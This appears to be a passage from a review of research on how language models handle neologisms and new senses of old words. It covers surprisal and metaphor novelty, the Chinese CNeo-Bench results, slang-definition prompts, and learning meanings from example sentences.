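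Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured how closely the two quantities go together in real models. They studied novel metaphors, which resemble semantic neologisms because they use an existing word in an unfamiliar way, as in "The arrested water shone and danced". Their corpus has 15,155 metaphorical words, each scored for how novel people found the metaphor. They compared those scores with the words' frequency and their surprisal in Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because Pythia's training data is public and its order is known, they could also count how often a model had seen each word at any point in training.

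The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Rarity is the negative logarithm of frequency.

| Measure | Correlation with novelty | Correlation with rarity in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity in general English | 0.66 | – |
| Rarity in Pythia's training data | 0.63 | – |
| Surprisal, 70 million parameters, early in training | 0.62 | 0.95 |
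| Surprisal, 70 million parameters, fully trained | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Surprisal, 1 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Surprisal, 12 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Word frequency, which ignores the rest of the sentence, predicted the novelty ratings better than any model's surprisal did. Smaller models' surprisal predicted the ratings better than larger models' did, but it also followed word frequency more closely.

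The early-training row comes from a comparison of 154 saved copies of the smallest model. After 128 updates, less than a thousandth of the way through its training text, the model's surprisal gave almost the same ranking as word frequency and agreed best with the novelty ratings. A researcher who chose the copy that best matched people's ratings would therefore get one that had learned little more than which words are common. Surprisal's correlations with frequency and with the ratings both fell as training went on, presumably because the model was learning to use context.

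The ratings are an imperfect measure of novelty. Raters scored *prying*, in a sentence about the "prying eyes" of submarine captains, high enough to count as a novel metaphor, although the phrase is a cliché. They may have been reacting partly to the word's rarity. The study therefore doesn't show that a word's rarity makes a metaphor novel, but it does show that surprisal can seem to reflect an unfamiliar meaning when it mostly reflects an unfamiliar word.

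The models in the NEO-BENCH ranking had 6 or 7 billion parameters. For the Pythia model of that size, the correlation between surprisal and rarity was about 0.45, so frequency probably explains only part of the ranking.

Comparing the same word in two senses controls for its frequency. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* with 104 words. Psycholinguists had placed each word at the end of two sentences, one with a conventional metaphor and one with a novel one. The researchers also had GPT-4o write 200 sentences that used ten words in both ways. Surprisal was moderately higher for the novel metaphors. The relationship between surprisal and novelty grew stronger with model size in these sets, but weaker in ordinary text, which mixes common and rare words.

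Surprisal therefore carries some information about sense, and larger models may be better at picking it up once frequency is controlled for. It would be useful to compare the surprisal of *ice* in a sentence about a blocked charger with its surprisal in one about a frozen pond, whereas comparing it with the surprisal of *doomscrolling* reveals little. Even then, a low surprisal would not prove that the model had interpreted the word correctly.

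### Old words in Chinese

*CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms in nine categories. Two of the categories allow a comparison like the one in NEO-BENCH. The 1,161 lexical items are new coinages, such as the Chinese for "keyboard warrior", and the 850 semantic items are old words with new senses. For example, *yangyu*, literally "fish farming", now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once.

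The models first defined each item without context. For each semantic item, they also received four sentences containing the word and had to pick the one that used the new sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | Definition: lexical | Definition: semantic | Picking the new-sense sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 95.8 |
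| GPT-5.1 | 49.1 | 54.9 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.7 | 39.2 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.5 | 30.0 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.2 | 19.3 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.8 | 4.5 | 31.1 |

Sixteen of the 18 models defined the semantic items more accurately than the lexical ones, and the average lead across all 18 was 2.9 points. For a single model, a lead of that size could easily be chance, though GPT-5.1's lead of almost six points probably isn't. Three native speakers took the same test on 100 items of each type and did slightly better on the lexical items (87%) than on the semantic ones (83%). The safest conclusion is that the two types were about equally hard. On NEO-BENCH, by contrast, OLMo Instruct scored 33 points lower on semantic neologisms than on lexical ones.

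Picking the right sentence was far easier than defining the word. Gemma 3 4B defined only 19.3% of the semantic items but picked the right sentence for 91.0%, so it must have picked correctly for at least about 89% of the items it couldn't define.

A model could pick out the new use without knowing the new sense. In one item, three sentences are about a pond in the yard, a grandfather who feeds his fish every morning, and a farm that also raises chickens and ducks. The fourth is about a woman who flirts with several people at once. A model that knows only that *yangyu* means fish farming can pick the fourth because fish farming makes no sense there. The prompt encourages this method by including the hint that the new use usually doesn't fit the word's original meaning and often has an internet or metaphorical flavor.

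The high scores show that models notice when an old sense doesn't fit, but the test doesn't require them to work out the new one. Zhao and colleagues interpret the scores more broadly, as a sign that current models handle different senses in context well.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The wording of the question is probably a large part of the explanation. NEO-BENCH asks "What is ice?" after five worked examples, which may hint at the kind of word involved. CNeo-Bench's prompt describes every item as a new word or internet slang term, which rules out an older meaning such as fish farming. That description adds very little for a new coinage, which has no older meaning to rule out.

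Denitto and Savoldi (2026) compared prompts with and without this kind of hint in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* They asked four models to define English queer slang terms, most of which had spread online, and took 1,024 example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a crowdsourced slang dictionary. In one prompt, they asked the model, as a "language expert", to define a term. In another, they told it that the term was queer slang. Some versions of each prompt also included an example sentence.

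They then judged 50 answers by hand for each pairing of two models with two prompts. Given only the term and the general prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined 70% of the terms correctly and Llama 4 Scout 64%. With the slang prompt and an example sentence, Claude got 100% right and Llama got 90% right and the other 10% partly right.

Without the hint, the models made both of the familiar kinds of error. Claude defined *ace*, which can refer to someone on the asexual spectrum, as great success or skill, and defined *fruity* by its everyday senses. For unfamiliar forms, the models sometimes answered that they did not know the term, treated it as a misspelling or made something up. Llama 4 gave an unrelated meaning for the abbreviation *afab* (assigned female at birth), and Claude gave *enbian* a false Chinese origin.

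Defining *fruity* as "like fruit" is hardly a mistake when the prompt is general, so the 70% understates what Claude knows. The manual check also changed both the hint and the example sentence at once. Only automatic scores are available for the hint alone, and they measure overlap with reference definitions. These scores rose with the slang prompt for every model, by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase fits the explanation, but the scores are too crude to show how much of the improvement came from the hint.

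Both models gave the right sense of one old term, *coming out*, when given only the term. Denitto and Savoldi suggest that this sense has become conventional enough for models to retrieve it unaided. The competition account would also predict this result for a sense that makes up a large share of a word's uses.

The training data is another likely cause. NEO-BENCH tested models from 2023 and early 2024, or older, on terms from 2020 to 2023, so some of the new senses were probably absent or very rare in the models' training data. Zhao and colleagues drew many items from public wikis that explain internet slang, and some of the items are many years old. A model trained on those pages would have seen a definition of each new sense next to the word. Kimi-K2.5's lead over GPT-5.1 also suggests that exposure to Chinese text matters. The lead was larger for lexical items (17 points) than for semantic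 ones (12 points), as one would expect if a lack of exposure is hardest to overcome when the word form itself is unfamiliar.

Zheng and colleagues' search method favored lexical neologisms. They looked for news headlines with patterns such as "What is it?" after a term, which supplied 778 of the 1,092 lexical neologisms but only 100 of the 217 semantic ones. A term with its own explanatory news story is easier to learn than one that people just use. The comparison in CNeo-Bench is fairer because both types came from the same kinds of source. CNeo-Bench uses "lexical" more broadly, for new coinages in general, some of which would count as morphological in NEO-BENCH.

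Some of the other differences between the benchmarks seem to explain less:

- **Popularity.** Zhao and colleagues dropped any term that returned fewer than five posts on the Chinese social platform RedNote. This removed only 158 of 4,917 entries. It should also have favored new coinages, because any post about real fish farming would let *yangyu* through.
- **Scoring.** Each benchmark used a language model to compare definitions with a reference. Both judges agreed with people about equally well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.74.
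- **Language.** Chinese coinages consist largely of characters that have meanings of their own, which should make new words easier to guess. That would produce a gap in favor of lexical items, the opposite of what the benchmark found.

None of these comparisons isolates a single cause. Running the same models on *ice* with and without the words "internet slang" in the question would show how much that phrase matters.

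### Recovery from example sentences

If a model fails on a neologism because it lacks information, a few sentences that use the word should help. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the 1,058 items that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. These items included 25.7% of the lexical neologisms and 21.8% of the semantic ones. The models retried them with one, two or three example sentences. With one sentence, they correctly defined 37% to 50% of the items, depending on the model, and with three sentences they defined 53% to 67%.

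These figures cover all nine categories together, and the example sentences may not account for all of the recovery. The items were selected because three models had failed on each of them once. Some failures were probably near misses that any change of prompt might have corrected, and there was no second attempt without examples for comparison. The sentences may also have been unusually helpful. A language model wrote them from the reference definition, and although people filtered the results, a sentence written to illustrate a meaning tends to be clearer than one from a real conversation.

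Zhao and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that the models had the knowledge but could not readily use it without context. That may be true of some items, but a model can also use context to work out a meaning it never learned. In KoAGE, Kim and colleagues found that one example was enough for models to define some words newer than their training data. The Chinese result probably reflects both recall and inference, which the recovery rate can't separate.

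With old words, an example sentence may also just show the model which of two known senses the question is about, as it probably does with *fruity*. By contrast, Denitto and Savoldi checked two models on the coinage *lesbotorium*, and both failed to define it on its own but worked out its meaning from a sentence. An example sentence can therefore help a model that chose the wrong known sense or one that didn't know the word, so an improvement doesn't show which error the model had made.

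Between a third and nearly half of the hard items remained unsolved even with three sentences. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models need explicit training on sounds and the shapes of characters. A lack of such training could explain failures on *886*, but not on ordinary words with new senses. Some unsolved items may have poor reference definitions, which could make three strong models fail on the same word.

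### Type as a stand-in for frequency

Neither benchmark reports accuracy by word frequency. Both show how models perform on old and new words, but an old word can be rare, and the label "semantic" doesn't indicate how often the word occurs in either sense. Deng and colleagues sorted NewTerm's terms into frequency bands, but they counted how often each word occurs, not each sense.

The selection methods also make a neologism's type a poor substitute for its frequency. Zheng and colleagues found 107 of the 217 semantic neologisms by searching among Reddit's less common words. They then kept terms whose popularity on Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for something, had risen in a suitable way. A new sense can pass this filter only if it visibly changes searches for the whole word, and a sense with a share of 0.2% would not.

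NEO-BENCH therefore probably contains few very common words whose new sense is still rare, apart from any that the researchers added by hand or found in headlines. The old sense should have the greatest advantage on such words. If so, NEO-BENCH may understate how badly models do on them.

Part of the problem in CNeo-Bench is how items are labeled. The Chinese word for "river crab" has become a euphemism for censorship because it sounds like the word for "harmony", which officials use to justify censorship. It is an old word with a new sense, but CNeo-Bench puts it in the homophone category, not the semantic one. The categories were hard to tell apart in general. All three annotators agreed on the category of only 78% of the items, and a senior reviewer decided the rest.

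Counting a word's occurrences can greatly overstate how often it is used in its slang sense, even in a slang dictionary. Denitto and Savoldi found 3,184 sentences containing their terms in Urban Dictionary entries and discarded 58% of them because the word had an unrelated meaning. In general text, words like *bear* and *tea* would have their slang senses far less often.

CNeo-Bench has 850 semantic items, enough for a better test. Researchers could split them in half by word frequency, and a ten-point difference in accuracy between the halves would probably show up clearly. NEO-BENCH's 87 items are too few for this. Researchers would also need to estimate how often each new sense occurs and compare common and rare words whose new senses are about equally frequent. Worse scores on the common words would point to competition from the old sense only if the new senses were matched this way.
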